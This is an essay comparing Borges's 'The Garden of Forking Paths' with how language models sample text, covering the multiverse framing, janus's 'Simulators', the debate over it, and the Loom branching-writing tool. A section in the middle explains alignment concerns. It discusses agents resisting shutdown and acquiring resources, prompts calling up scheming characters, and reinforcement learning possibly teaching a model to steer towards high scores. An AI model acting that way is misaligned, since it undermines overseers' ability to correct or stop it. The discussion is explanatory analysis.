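# Borges's "The Garden of Forking Paths" as a metaphor for language models

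## Borges's story and how a language model writes

"The Garden of Forking Paths" (1941) by Jorge Luis Borges is a detective story about ten pages long. It describes an imaginary novel in which every possible outcome of every event happens. Borges, an Argentine writer and librarian, never wrote that novel or any other. People who work on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have borrowed it as a metaphor because such a program can continue the same opening in an enormous number of ways. The computer scientists Léon Bottou and Bernhard Schölkopf, for instance, use Borges's garden to describe what the models do. How well the comparison holds depends on exactly what the imaginary novel contains and what the program computes.

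### The spy's confession

The story is presented as a signed statement by Yu Tsun, a former English teacher in Tsingtao who is spying for Germany in Staffordshire in 1916. He knows where the British have put a new artillery park on the River Ancre in France, but he has no way to send the place's name to Berlin. Captain Richard Madden, an Irishman in English service, has just caught Yu Tsun's contact and will reach Yu Tsun by the end of the day. Yu Tsun looks in the telephone book, finds the one person who can carry the message, and takes a train towards the village of Ashgrove. Madden just misses the train, which gives Yu Tsun a forty-minute lead.

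The person in the telephone book is Stephen Albert, a former missionary who has become a sinologist. Yu Tsun chose him for his surname. By coincidence, Albert has translated the one surviving work of Yu Tsun's great-grandfather, Ts'ui Pên, who gave up the governorship of Yunnan to write a novel and to build a labyrinth in which everyone would get lost. Ts'ui Pên worked for thirteen years, until a stranger murdered him. His family found no labyrinth and could make no sense of the novel. Yu Tsun has looked at it himself and found that the hero dies in the third chapter and is alive in the fourth.

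Albert explains what the book is, and Yu Tsun is deeply moved. Then Yu Tsun sees Madden coming up the garden path. He asks to look at one of Albert's documents again, and when Albert turns to the drawer, Yu Tsun shoots him. The English newspapers report that Yu Tsun has murdered a scholar named Albert. Yu Tsun's chief in Berlin reads them and works out that the artillery is at the town of Albert, and the Germans bomb it. Yu Tsun tells the story while he waits to be hanged.

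### Albert's solution

Albert supposes that Ts'ui Pên's book and his labyrinth are the same thing. Ts'ui Pên had said once that he was retiring to write a book and another time that he was retiring to build a labyrinth, so everyone assumed he meant two projects. Because his pavilion stood in a garden, his heirs imagined the labyrinth as a maze on the ground.

Albert had two clues. The first was a legend that the labyrinth was to be strictly infinite, so he tried to think how a book could be infinite. It could be circular, with a last page identical to the first. It could work like the night in the *Thousand and One Nights* when Scheherazade begins to tell the story of the *Thousand and One Nights*, and so risks returning to the same night forever. Or fathers could hand it down to sons, with each generation adding a chapter. None of these ideas fit the novel, whose hero dies and is later alive.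 The second clue was a scrap of a letter in which Ts'ui Pên leaves his garden of forking paths "to the various futures (not to all)". Because Ts'ui Pên left the garden to futures, Albert concluded that its paths fork in time, not in space. When he reread the novel with that in mind, the contradictions made sense.

A character in ordinary fiction who faces several alternatives takes one and the others disappear, but in Ts'ui Pên's novel the character takes all of them. In Albert's example, a man called Fang has a secret, a stranger calls at his door, and Fang decides to kill him. Fang may kill the stranger, the stranger may kill Fang, both may escape, or both may die. The novel contains all of these outcomes, and each leads to further forks. The hero is dead in chapter three and alive in chapter four because the two chapters belong to different futures.

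The paths can also meet again. Albert gives the example of Yu Tsun arriving at Albert's house, as an enemy in one possible past and as a friend in another. He then reads aloud two versions of a chapter about an army, both ending with the same words. In one, the soldiers cross a bleak mountain that makes them value their lives less, and they win easily. In the other, they pass through a palace during a festival, the battle seems to them a continuation of the party, and they also win.

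Albert's last argument is that Ts'ui Pên's novel is a riddle whose answer is time. Ts'ui Pên cared about the problem of time more than any other, and philosophical argument takes up a good part of the novel, yet the word "time" never occurs in it. Albert asks Yu Tsun which word a riddle has to avoid if its answer is chess, and Yu Tsun replies "chess".

Albert's theory is attractive, but the evidence for it is weaker than he suggests. The contradictory chapters fit a book of forking times, but they fit a heap of drafts equally well, which is how Yu Tsun had always read them. Albert also put the chapters in order himself, and he admits as much when he says "I believe I have re-established" the original arrangement. And a manuscript written over thirteen years can't hold every outcome of every event, so it contains only some of the paths. Albert half concedes this when he calls the book an incomplete,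 though not false, image of the universe.

In the story around the novel, each character can take only one path. Yu Tsun tells Albert that he is grateful to him in every possible time. Albert replies that in one of them they are enemies, and within minutes Yu Tsun kills him. Earlier, on the train, Yu Tsun had advised anyone planning something atrocious to imagine it already done and the future as fixed as the past. This helps him carry out the murder but not live with it. Even if he spared Albert in another time, that does not comfort him, and his statement ends with contrition and weariness.

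### The Library of Babel and *April March*

The library in Borges's "The Library of Babel", also published in 1941, is easy to confuse with Ts'ui Pên's novel. It holds every possible 410-page book in an alphabet of 25 signs, counting the space, the comma and the full stop. With 40 lines to a page and about 80 characters to a line, each book has about 1,312,000 characters. The number of books is 25 to that power, or roughly a 1 followed by 1.8 million zeros. The collection is finite, and nearly all of it is gibberish.

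Ts'ui Pên's chapters contradict one another, but none of them is gibberish. Each reads as a chapter, and its events could follow from what happened before the fork. In the versions Albert mentions, for example, Fang may kill the stranger or run away from him.

*April March* is a novel by Herbert Quain, an Irish author whom Borges made up in order to review him. Its structure is much closer to that of Ts'ui Pên's novel, except that it branches backwards from an outcome to its possible causes instead of forwards. The first chapter describes a scene. Three more chapters describe different days that could have come before it, and each of those has three possible days before it in turn. A reader can combine the 13 chapters (1 + 3 + 9) into nine short novels with the same ending. Quain's tree stops after two forks, while Albert puts no limit on Ts'ui Pên's.

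### What physicists and hypertext writers made of it

Sixteen years after the story was published, Hugh Everett, a doctoral student at Princeton, proposed what is now called the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Quantum theory describes an unmeasured particle as a combination of all the results a measurement could give, but anyone who measures it sees only one. The standard explanation was that measurement makes the combination collapse at random into a single result. Everett argued that the combination never collapses and instead comes to include the observer, so that each part of it contains an observer who has seen one definite result.

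Few people noticed the idea until the physicist Bryce DeWitt (1970), in *Quantum mechanics and reality*, presented it as a universe that keeps splitting into "mutually unobservable but equally real worlds". In this picture, when a radioactive atom may or may not trigger the poisoning of a cat, the cat lives in one world and dies in another. Every quantum transition on every star splits the universe in the same way. DeWitt still remembered his shock at the thought of more than 10^100 slightly imperfect copies of oneself.

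Everett's theory clearly resembles Albert's speech, and physicists made the connection in print. *The Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (Everett, Wheeler and colleagues, 1973), edited by DeWitt and Neill Graham, published the long version of Everett's thesis. Between its preface and table of contents, the book quotes the passage in which Albert describes a web of diverging, converging and parallel times, followed by a sentence from William James about possibilities. An article in the magazine The Believer, written for the thesis's fiftieth anniversary, attributes the choice of both quotations to DeWitt. The connection also appears in popular science. In a 1994 passage that de Toro (2018) reproduces, Michio Kaku explains Everett's universes and then quotes Albert's line about time forking towards innumerable futures.

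The physicist Alberto Rojo (2005), in *The Garden of the Forking Worlds*, looked into whether the physicists got the idea from Borges. According to Kavenna (2026), in *Mass surveillance, the metaverse, making America ‘great again’*, DeWitt had not known the story, and Borges told Rojo that his only knowledge of physics came from his father, who once showed him how a barometer works. "Physicists are so imaginative!" Borges added. DeWitt's answer seems inconsistent with the epigraph in his own book. He probably didn't know the story when he took up Everett's theory and came across it later, before 1973. This is a guess, since Kavenna doesn't say what period his answer referred to.

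Borges could hardly have borrowed from Everett's theory, which did not exist yet. Nautilus' *The Multiverse as Muse* points out that even Erwin Schrödinger's remark in Dublin, that the alternatives in his equations might "all really happen simultaneously", came eleven years after the story. Rodríguez González, in *Cruces entre la literatura y la ciencia*, concludes that Borges created this knowledge before quantum physics did. That goes too far, because Borges had a picture of branching time, whereas Everett was addressing a problem about measurement and argued that the existing equations would solve it unmodified.

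Ts'ui Pên's novel and Everett's theory also differ in content. Everett's branches have weights, which follow from the equations and match the frequencies that physicists observe in the laboratory. Albert never gives odds for the novel's paths, though he comes closest when he says that he and Yu Tsun do not exist in most of the branching times. The novel's paths cross and rejoin, while no one in one of DeWitt's worlds can observe another. The novel forks when something happens to a character, whereas a quantum universe forks wherever particles interact in the right way, whether or not anyone is there.

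Writers of hypertext, which readers navigate by choosing links, had a more practical interest in the story. *The New Media Reader*, an anthology of the field's founding documents, opens with it and credits Borges with inventing the hypertext novel. Stuart Moulthrop made an unpublished hypertext version of the story in 1987, and later named his hypertext novel about the Gulf War *Victory Garden*, partly in Borges's honour. Julio Cortázar had already tried something similar on paper with *Hopscotch* (1963), which invites readers to take its chapters in either of two orders. In all these works, the reader only chooses a route through branches that a person had to write, so the number of branches stays small.

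### One token at a time

Nobody has to write a language model's branches in advance. The model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, called the prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A much simpler procedure, called sampling, then picks one token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end or reaches a length limit.

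The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over a vast amount of text and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside it so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues any text in the style of the opening, whether that is a recipe or a spy's confession. The chatbots most people use have had further training, called post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Post-training changes the probabilities, but the model still writes one token at a time.

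One complete sequence of tokens after a prompt is a path. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(x1 … xT | prompt) = ∏ P(xt | prompt, x1 … xt−1)

Here x1 is the first token after the prompt, xT is the last, and ∏ means "multiply together for every t from 1 to T". The bar means "given". The probability of each token depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it, so a murder on the first page of a story can change the probability of a hanging on the last page.

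Suppose the prompt is "A stranger calls at the door, and Fang", and the model gives the next word a probability of 0.5 for "kills", 0.3 for "hides" and 0.2 for "welcomes". These numbers are invented, and a real model would spread some probability over thousands of other tokens. Suppose also that the text soon reaches a second fork, where Fang either lives or dies. The example leaves out the words between the two forks.

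| First fork | Second fork | Probability of the path |
|---|---|---|
| kills (0.5) | lives (0.5) | 0.25 |
| kills (0.5) | dies (0.5) | 0.25 |
| hides (0.3) | lives (0.9) | 0.27 |
| hides (0.3) | dies (0.1) | 0.03 |
| welcomes (0.2) | lives (0.6) | 0.12 |
| welcomes (0.2) | dies (0.4) | 0.08 |

The probabilities of the six paths add up to 1. Fang survives on three of them, for a total of 0.25 + 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.64. The most likely single path begins with "hides", even though "kills" is the more likely first word. A program that always took the most likely token would start with "kills" and miss that path.

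Users can also adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, so those at Fang's first fork go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots instead, and they become about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. The same model with the same prompt therefore tends to produce more varied stories at a higher temperature.

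The real numbers are far larger than three options and two forks. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion possible sequences of two tokens. For ten tokens, roughly a short sentence, there are 50,257^10, or about 10^47. For eleven, there are more possible sequences than atoms in the Earth.

As a bare list of strings, the tree is the Library of Babel again. The model gives every token a probability above zero at every step, so every string of ten tokens is somewhere on the tree. The probabilities bring the tree closer to Ts'ui Pên's novel. Nearly all of those 10^47 sequences are so unlikely that nobody will ever draw them, and a good model puts most of the remaining probability on text that makes sense. Many samplers also discard the least likely tokens before choosing, so some futures have a probability of exactly zero, which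 would give Ts'ui Pên's "(not to all)" a technical meaning.

Each sensible path is also improbable, because it is long. If every token in a 500-token story had a probability of 0.9, the whole story would have a probability of about 10^-23. Two runs of the model at ordinary settings will therefore almost never produce the same long text.

A path is more precisely defined than a branch of Everett's universe. It is a list of tokens, and anyone who has the model can calculate its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* explains that a "world" in that theory is a term people use to describe their experience, not a rigorously defined mathematical entity.

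Rejoining works differently from the way it does in the novel. Two paths may arrive at the same sentence, as the two chapters about the army do, but on the tree they remain separate, because the earlier tokens differ and the model computes the next step from all of them. If Yu Tsun comes to the house as an enemy on one path and as a friend on another, an identical sentence about his arrival leaves the odds of a gunshot quite different. (This assumes that the earlier text still fits within the length the model can take in.)

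The main difference between the novel and a language model is that Ts'ui Pên wrote down as many of the alternatives as he had time for, while the model writes only one. It computes probabilities for "hides" and "welcomes", but once the sampler has drawn "kills", the rest of the text follows from the killing. A reader who wants to know what happens when Fang hides has to go back to that point and run the model again.

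## The claim that a language model generates a multiverse of text

Users who run a model again from an earlier point can keep the first continuation as well as the new one. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) built a theory of writing with AI on this fact in *Multiversal views on language models*. They worked with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI had released the year before. If a user generates ten continuations of a prompt, and then ten more from the end of each, there are a hundred paths after the second round and a thousand after the third. The paths form a tree with the prompt at its root, and Reynolds and McDonell call this tree a multiverse.

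A thousand paths are a tiny sample of the full multiverse, which contains every continuation the model could produce, each with its probability. The main difficulty with the claim is that the model may not "generate" the rest in any useful sense.

### Everett and Deutsch

Reynolds and McDonell compare the tree with the many-worlds interpretation. The text so far corresponds to the present state of the universe, and the model to the physical law that governs what can follow. Neither the text nor the quantum state determines a single future. Once two branches separate, they develop independently, so nothing that happens after Fang kills the stranger affects the branch in which he hides.

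Their second comparison comes from David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing and defends the many-worlds interpretation. Deutsch imagined a virtual-reality generator, a machine that simulates an environment and responds correctly to whatever the user does. A universal one could simulate every environment that physics allows. Reynolds and McDonell regard language models as a first, rough approximation of this machine. The user describes people and objects in words, and the model can work out many different things that might happen to them.

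Everett's theory is the worse fit of the two. All its branches exist, whereas a language model computes only the paths that somebody samples. Sampling is closer to the random collapse that Everett rejected. In a comment on *Language Ex Machina*, the pseudonymous writer janus similarly compares each draw from GPT to a quantum measurement that adds a detail the laws had left open. Quantum branches can also cancel each other out before they separate, as overlapping waves do, but token probabilities can't because they are never negative.

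Deutsch's machine is a better analogy for the unsampled paths. A film of a flight over the Alps and a flight simulator can show the same pictures for an hour, but the simulator would have shown something else if the pilot had turned left. Its program already determines what the pilot would see after a left turn, though it doesn't compute that view until a pilot makes the turn. Similarly, the model determines the probabilities of everything that could follow "hides", even on a run where the sampler drew "kills" and those probabilities were never computed. So "generates" is too strong a word for most of the tree, because the model defines the whole multiverse but generates only the parts that people ask for.

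### One text, several hidden presents

Reynolds and McDonell distinguish two reasons why a text can continue in different ways. Dynamic multiplicity means that one present situation has many possible futures. In their example, a reader can imagine a hero resolving a dilemma in more than one way. Interpretational multiplicity means that one text is consistent with several present situations, because no description mentions everything. For instance, the chapters so far may not reveal whether a mentor is good or evil. The two kinds combine, since the story has many possible futures in either case.

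A little arithmetic shows how hidden facts affect the next step. If s stands for a hidden fact, an ideal predictor would calculate

P(next | text) = Σ P(s | text) × P(next | text, s)

where Σ means "add up over every possible s". Suppose the text so far makes it 70% likely that the mentor is good and 30% likely that he is evil. A good mentor would tell the hero to leave his sword at home with probability 0.1, and an evil one with probability 0.6. (These numbers are invented.) The probability that the mentor gives this advice is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. If the sampler draws it, the probability that the mentor is evil rises to 0.18 / 0.25, or 72%. One random draw about the sword has changed the best explanation of everything the mentor did earlier.

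An early version of *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an introduction to a bound collection of janus's essays, describes base models in much the same way. A text rarely contains enough information to show which process produced it, so the model's predictions reflect a weighted mixture of the processes that could have. A real model may only approximate this mixture, and it need not contain anything that corresponds neatly to a possibility such as "the mentor is evil".

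This second kind of multiplicity brings language models closer to Borges's story than the tree alone does. In the story, Yu Tsun's two possible pasts, as Albert's enemy and as his friend, merge at Albert's house, but paths on the tree can't merge. A prompt that begins with Yu Tsun at the gate, without saying why he came, does leave both pasts possible, and later text may rule one out. Herbert Quain's *April March* also gives one event several possible pasts, but Quain writes them all out, while the model's output usually ends up fitting one of them.

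"Role play with large language models" (Murray Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the example of twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot can play the first role and say that it has thought of something. But no object appears in the text, and each answer only has to be consistent with the previous ones. When the other player gives up and asks what the object was, the model names one that fits. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. The paper describes this as a set of possible objects that shrinks as the game goes on.

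In a game with only four equally likely objects (a cat, an eagle, a piano and a pencil), a yes to "Is it alive?" leaves the cat and the eagle, and either could be the answer at the end. A person who secretly picked one of the four at random would produce the same conversations equally often, so a single game can't show whether the object was chosen in advance. Going back and asking again can, because the person would name the same object every time.

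The example doesn't hold for every chatbot. A reasoning model can write "eagle" in its hidden notes before the first question, which commits it to that object as long as the notes stay in the text it works from. Even without notes, the numbers inside a model might make one object much more likely than the others from the beginning, so that regenerating the reply would mostly produce that object.

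### Is a chess engine a multiverse generator?

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, doubts that the multiverse framing adds much, because many other things branch too. The chess program Stockfish, for example, scores every available move, and a simple formula can turn those scores into probabilities. Anyone could then sample moves, keep all the resulting games and draw them as a tree. The commenter points out that "Stockfish is a multiverse generator" would be just as true but would strike nobody as beautiful, and suspects that the original phrase appeals because people read so much into text.

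One possible answer is that a chess engine's scores don't determine how probable each move is. Suppose Stockfish scores three moves at 0.5, 0.3 and −2. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, gives about 0.53, 0.43 and 0.04. If the user multiplies the scores by ten first, it gives about 0.88, 0.12 and almost zero. Neither result is the correct one, because the scores measure how good the moves are, not how often anyone plays them. A language model's temperature setting also rescales its scores, but at a temperature of 1 the model uses the probabilities that training fitted to real text, which are estimates of how such a text would continue.

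A chess engine that has learned to win can't take the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and continue playing like him, because it looks for the best move. By contrast, a base model given the first page of a bad detective story will probably write a bad second page.

Hidden presents provide another, weaker answer. A chess position has no hidden facts that matter, so a chess tree has only dynamic multiplicity. But the commenter also lists a poker program, and poker does have hidden facts. To a player who has seen only their own two cards, an opponent could hold any of 1,225 pairs. The rules of poker determine those possibilities in advance, though, while nobody could list everything that might be hidden about a mentor in a story.

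The commenter is right that branching isn't unique to language models. A program trained to predict the moves of human chess players would also generate a multiverse in the full sense, with meaningful probabilities, but its branches would contain only chess. Language models are unusual in the range of their branches, which can include a chess game, the people playing it and a murder in the next room.

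### The model as a rule

Reynolds and McDonell were mainly interested in fiction and tools for writing it, including an early version of Loom. In 2022 janus published "Simulators", a long LessWrong essay about what kind of thing a language model is. AI theorists already had several categories for advanced systems. An agent pursues a goal, an oracle answers questions truthfully, and a tool does one job. Given the right prompt, GPT-3 could behave like any of these, but janus argued that none of these categories described it.

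janus proposed to think of the model as a rule, like the laws of physics. The rule is the simulator. The characters and processes that appear in the text are simulacra, which develop according to the rule. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics don't know the material, even though those laws governed every movement of the student's pen. Another student under the same laws may get full marks. In janus's view, people who say that GPT got a question wrong often make this mistake, because a different prompt might have produced a character who got it right.

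This had practical consequences. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, in its later wording, gives the example of sorting a list of numbers, which GPT-3 did better when the prompt looked like an online tutorial's demonstration of Python's sorting command. In "Simulators", janus puts the accuracy gain from Python prompts at 400%.

A rule can also govern characters with opposing goals. The same model writes the murderer's plan and the detective's deductions, and it may then have the murderer make a careless mistake that ruins the plan, because such stories tend to go that way. janus generalised this into the "prediction orthogonality thesis", under which a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of competence up to the model's own limit.

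The idea mattered to people working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of their theory concerned a single powerful agent with a fixed goal. Whatever its goal, such an agent would tend to resist shutdown and acquire resources, since both would help it succeed. janus argued that a base model's training creates no such incentive. During training, the model is scored on how well it predicts each token of existing text, not on the consequences of text it writes. Training therefore doesn't reward it for steering a conversation towards predictable topics or for staying switched on.

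This didn't make the models safe. A prompt can still call up a character who schemes and resists shutdown, and the character's plans could work in the real world if someone connects the model to it. The essay left open whether a model could develop goals of its own during training, despite the argument about incentives. But it gave researchers a way to ask whether worrying behaviour belonged to the model in general or to one character on one path.

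### The dispute over "simulation"

"Simulators" became one of the best-known essays on language models, but a later review on LessWrong called its core thesis wrong. The reviewer takes a simulator to be something that predicts a system by working out how the system changes from one moment to the next, as a weather simulation does with air and water. The reviewer doubts that GPT does anything similar with the people whose writing it predicts.

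The review's best example involves a hash, a code that a computer can easily calculate from a piece of text but can't in practice turn back into that text. Suppose a web page shows a hash followed by the original text. The person who made the page started with the text, calculated the hash and put it first. A model processing the page from left to right gets the hash first and has to predict the text. Imitating the person's steps wouldn't help, because they start with the text the model has to predict. The reviewer also compares the model with an actor, who may read up on a historical period and plan a difficult scene, though the character does neither.

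Several people replied that the reviewer was attacking a claim janus hadn't made. On their reading, the simulation is the text as it grows. Each added token moves it forward one step, and the model supplies the rule for that step. They think "Simulators" takes almost no position on how the model computes the step. One of them drew a parallel with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system that forecasts the weather from patterns in past weather, without working through the physics of each small parcel of air.

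The reviewer answered that almost anything that runs step by step is a simulator in this weaker sense, and asked what predictions follow from using the word. A defender suggested, as a rule of thumb, that one can guess what a base model will write by working out what real process most probably produced the text so far and what that process would write next. The defender admitted that this isn't literally true, since a model can't compute every answer that an author might have looked up. The reviewer thought the rule only restated what the model was trained to do.

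The weaker reading is better supported, and it is enough for the comparison with Borges. Ts'ui Pên could write the scene at the door by finding a next sentence that fitted, without recreating Fang's brain. But janus's wording encouraged the stronger reading, for example by describing the ideal predictor as one that reverse-engineers the physics behind its training text. Some readers drew bad conclusions from it. According to the reviewer, people predicted that language models could never outperform humans because they only simulated humans, but the models have since done so on some of the tasks in question. Others decided that making the models larger would be harmless, which doesn't follow from either reading.

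janus's own response was that "Simulators" mostly makes obvious points, and that its contribution was to supply words for them. One enthusiastic reader agreed. They had felt for years that many statements about GPT were wrong, and had needed a fresh argument each time until the essay gave them a single name for the mistake.

### What post-training changed

The rule of thumb was meant for base models, which the reviewer considered almost irrelevant by then. Companies had moved on from them because they are hard to use for practical tasks. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* explains that it is difficult to write a document that a base model would probably continue with, for example, a bug-free version of the exact program a customer wants. Developers therefore added reinforcement learning, in which they score complete answers written by the model and adjust it to make high-scoring answers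 more likely.

The preface's author, an admirer of the essays, admits that this "foiled some of Janus's old frameworks" and that janus had to start again. Chatbots have stable default personalities, and janus now mostly studies those personalities and the models' welfare. The author still thinks the early work is useful, because developers build chatbots from base models, which supply most of their knowledge. The assistant begins as a character that the base model simulates, and training with rewards then makes that character the default.

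Post-training most weakens the argument about incentives, which assumed that the model never writes text during training and is never scored on it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes text and is scored on the result, so it could in principle learn to steer events towards whatever earns a high score. Post-training also weakens the claim that the model favours no particular character, since developers use it to make the model favour one. The claim that the model generates a multiverse still holds, because the model still gives every possible next token a probability, though post-training changes how varied the likely paths are. It also still makes sense to treat the assistant as a character and to ask what other characters the same model could produce.

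### The debt to Borges

Neither the 2021 paper nor the body of "Simulators" mentions Borges. Reynolds and McDonell took the idea of a multiverse from Everett's physics and from Deutsch, and they also cite research on hypertext. In "Simulators", janus writes of "Everett branches" and quotes the French theorist Jean Baudrillard, whose book *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981) shares its vocabulary with the essay.

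Reynolds, McDonell and janus may still have encountered Borges indirectly, through hypertext research or the epigraph in DeWitt's collection. Neither connection shows that any of them had the story in mind, and anyone who presses "regenerate" a few times could think of a branching text without it.

*Prophecies*, janus's collage of real and GPT-written quotations about AI, shows a clearer trace of a different Borges story. It includes a line from Baudrillard about the map coming before the territory, which he wrote while discussing Borges's fable of an empire whose mapmakers draw a map as large as the empire. At least one published version also quotes Italo Calvino, Umberto Eco and Stanisław Lem, but not Borges.

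## Loom, a writing tool that shows the branches

janus first used GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game in which the player types an action and the model writes what happens next. OpenAI later gave janus direct access to the model. According to the early version of *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, AI Dungeon and OpenAI's own page for trying out the model both produced only one continuation at a time. janus built Loom to produce several and keep them all, and the idea of a text multiverse helped inspire the design.

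### A session in Loom

Suppose a user types "A stranger calls at the door, and Fang" and asks for three continuations. Loom stores each one as a node, a passage of text attached to the prompt. Fang kills the stranger in the first, hides in the second, and makes tea in the third. The user likes the second but rewrites its last sentence. Loom can save the rewritten passage as a new node beside the old one, so the model's original wording stays in the tree.

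The user then asks for three continuations of the rewritten passage. The model receives only the prompt and the passages that lead to this point. If all three continuations are dull, the user can go back to the first fork and continue from the killing instead.

According to the feature list for socketteer's *loom*, the public copy of the code, a user can select a single token and step through its alternatives, which Loom calls "counterfactual" tokens. A user can also give the model a hidden note, called memory, and change it from node to node. A writer can use the note to settle facts that the story leaves open, for example by making the stranger Fang's brother on one branch and a policeman on another.

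Loom has two main views. The reading view shows a single history, from the prompt to the current node, as continuous text. The tree view shows all the nodes with lines between them, and the user can collapse, move or edit branches there. Ts'ui Pên's heirs had something like the nodes without the lines, and Albert in effect added the lines when he put the chapters in order.

A third display, the "block multiverse", shows probabilities. Each possible next token appears as a block whose size reflects its probability, and the tokens that could follow it appear as smaller blocks. In the earlier example with Fang, the model gave "hides" a probability of 0.3. Of that, 0.27 belonged to the path on which he then lives and 0.03 to the path on which he dies, so the block for his death after hiding would be a sliver. If the user clicks "hides", Loom enlarges that block to fill the display and divides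 the probabilities inside it by 0.3, so the two outcomes become 0.9 and 0.1. The user can also type in a real continuation, which Loom colours black, to see the probability the model assigned to it.

This display comes closer than the tree view to showing the multiverse itself, because it includes tokens that the sampler never drew. But it can only show a short way ahead, because the number of blocks multiplies with every token. The user opens it with a button labelled "Wavefunction" and fills it in with one labelled "Propagate", both terms from physics. Its name probably alludes to the "block universe", a view of time in which past, present and future are equally real.

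### Deciding where to branch

A program could build a tree automatically by adding, say, three branches every twenty tokens, but some of those forks would be in bad places. After "Once upon a", the model may give "time" a probability of 0.99, so a second branch would have to begin with a very unlikely token. Elsewhere, the model may have many good options, but the program would not branch.

Reynolds and McDonell suggest adaptive branching instead. At each step, the program adds distinct next tokens until their total probability passes a threshold. If it takes the likeliest tokens first and the threshold is 0.9, "time" passes it alone and the text doesn't fork. A more open choice might look like this, with invented numbers:

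| Next token | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| kills | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| hides | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| welcomes | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| ignores | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| sings | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The first three tokens together reach only 0.85, so the program adds a fourth and then stops. Fang therefore has four branches, none of which has him sing.

Real forks can be much wider. *First Cloth* (2026) records an early test of a Loom-like program called coloom, in which GPT-4's base model continued the line "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine,". The most likely next token was "working", at about 15%, and the top five together had about 36%. The fifth had 2.8%, and each remaining token had at most that, so a threshold of 0.9 would have required at least 25 branches at this point. In practice, a writer would need a lower threshold or a limit on the number of branches.

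coloom sampled two. The branch that began with "working" became a love story between a woman called Becky and what may be a machine. The other began with "as", which had a probability of about 2%, and told of a boy whose loom grows into a computer while an old woman becomes lonelier. It is tempting to credit the first token with the difference, but the sampler also drew every later token at random. To find out whether "working" tends to lead to romance, someone would have to generate many continuations from each of the two tokens and compare them.

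Adaptive branching also measures uncertainty about the next token rather than about the plot. If the model gives similar probabilities to "kills", "murders" and "slays", the result is three branches in which the stranger dies. Ts'ui Pên's novel forks when the outcomes differ, whatever the wording. MIT CSAIL's *Conceptual Multiverse Demo* is closer to the novel because its forks are different answers to a question. The model works through a series of such questions, and each combination of answers leads to its own output.

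### Making paths meet

Unlike Ts'ui Pên's paths, a model's paths never rejoin by themselves, so Reynolds and McDonell's interface lets a person merge nodes by hand, leading different branches into the same passage. A person can also make a loop by linking a passage back to an earlier one. A story made of one such loop would be the circular book that Albert considered and rejected.

When a writer merges branches in Loom, they have to check that whatever follows fits every past that leads to it. In Ts'ui Pên's novel, an army marches to victory over a bleak mountain in one version and through a palace in another. Suppose a Loom user joins both versions to one account of the victory. The model can continue that account only from a particular text. If the text includes the mountain, the continuation may mention frostbite, which makes no sense to a reader who came through the palace.

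The pseudonymous essayist Gwern ran into the same limit in 2021 while designing a game. AI Dungeon was expensive because every turn required a run of the model, and usually only one player saw the result. In *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, Gwern proposed saving each generated page in a tree that all players share. A player would choose from about five options on each page, and the model would run only when somebody reached a page that didn't exist yet. A new page would almost never match an existing one word for word, so branches would rarely rejoin on their own. Players would add the loops and meeting points themselves.

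A complete tree ten turns deep has 2,047 pages with two options per page and about 12 million with five, so the saving depends on players mostly taking the same routes. Gwern expected them to, because better options would replace unpopular ones on the list.

Gwern refers to Borges's Library of Babel, not the garden. Each continuation a player chooses brings them closer to one particular book in the library, and going back to choose differently leads to other books. That suits a game in which players search for good pages among a huge number of possible ones. But the proposed tree, with its consecutive scenes and alternative outcomes, looks much more like Ts'ui Pên's novel.

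### Selection as authorship

Readers of Ts'ui Pên's novel have to face every outcome, while a Loom user discards most of them. Gwern estimated that about one in twenty of GPT-3's attempts was good and that the rest ranged from "meh" to "atrocious". A user who picks the best of ten continuations at each of twenty forks reads 200 passages and keeps 20. Those choices select one of 10^20 possible routes. Even if the user typed nothing after the prompt, different choices would have led to a different story.

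Each choice also affects what the model writes next, and janus used this deliberately in fiction. The later version of *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* explains that janus chose dreamlike and incoherent passages, then worked the incoherence into the plot. Eventually the characters began to suspect, correctly, that an incoherent AI was simulating them.

*Language Ex Machina* is an essay made in much the same way. The words came from code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model trained on text and computer code. janus gave it only a heading, "Natural Language as Executable Code", and the symbol that marks a quotation in web formatting. The model began with a quotation, which it attributed to the novelist William Gibson. janus then selected continuations in Loom and made occasional small edits. The finished essay is a long, feverish piece about language models. Its links mostly lead nowhere,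 and its quotations seem to be largely invented.

One of them is from Borges. In the model's version, a cartographer of Uqbar draws "a map of the Empire whose size was that of the Empire". This mixes up two Borges stories. The map fable has a guild of mapmakers and doesn't name the empire, and Uqbar is a made-up country from "Tlön, Uqbar, Orbis Tertius". The essay uses the map to introduce the question of whether a language can be a complete model of the world. It never mentions the garden of forking paths, although a later passage describes time as an endless maze with more paths than anyone could explore.

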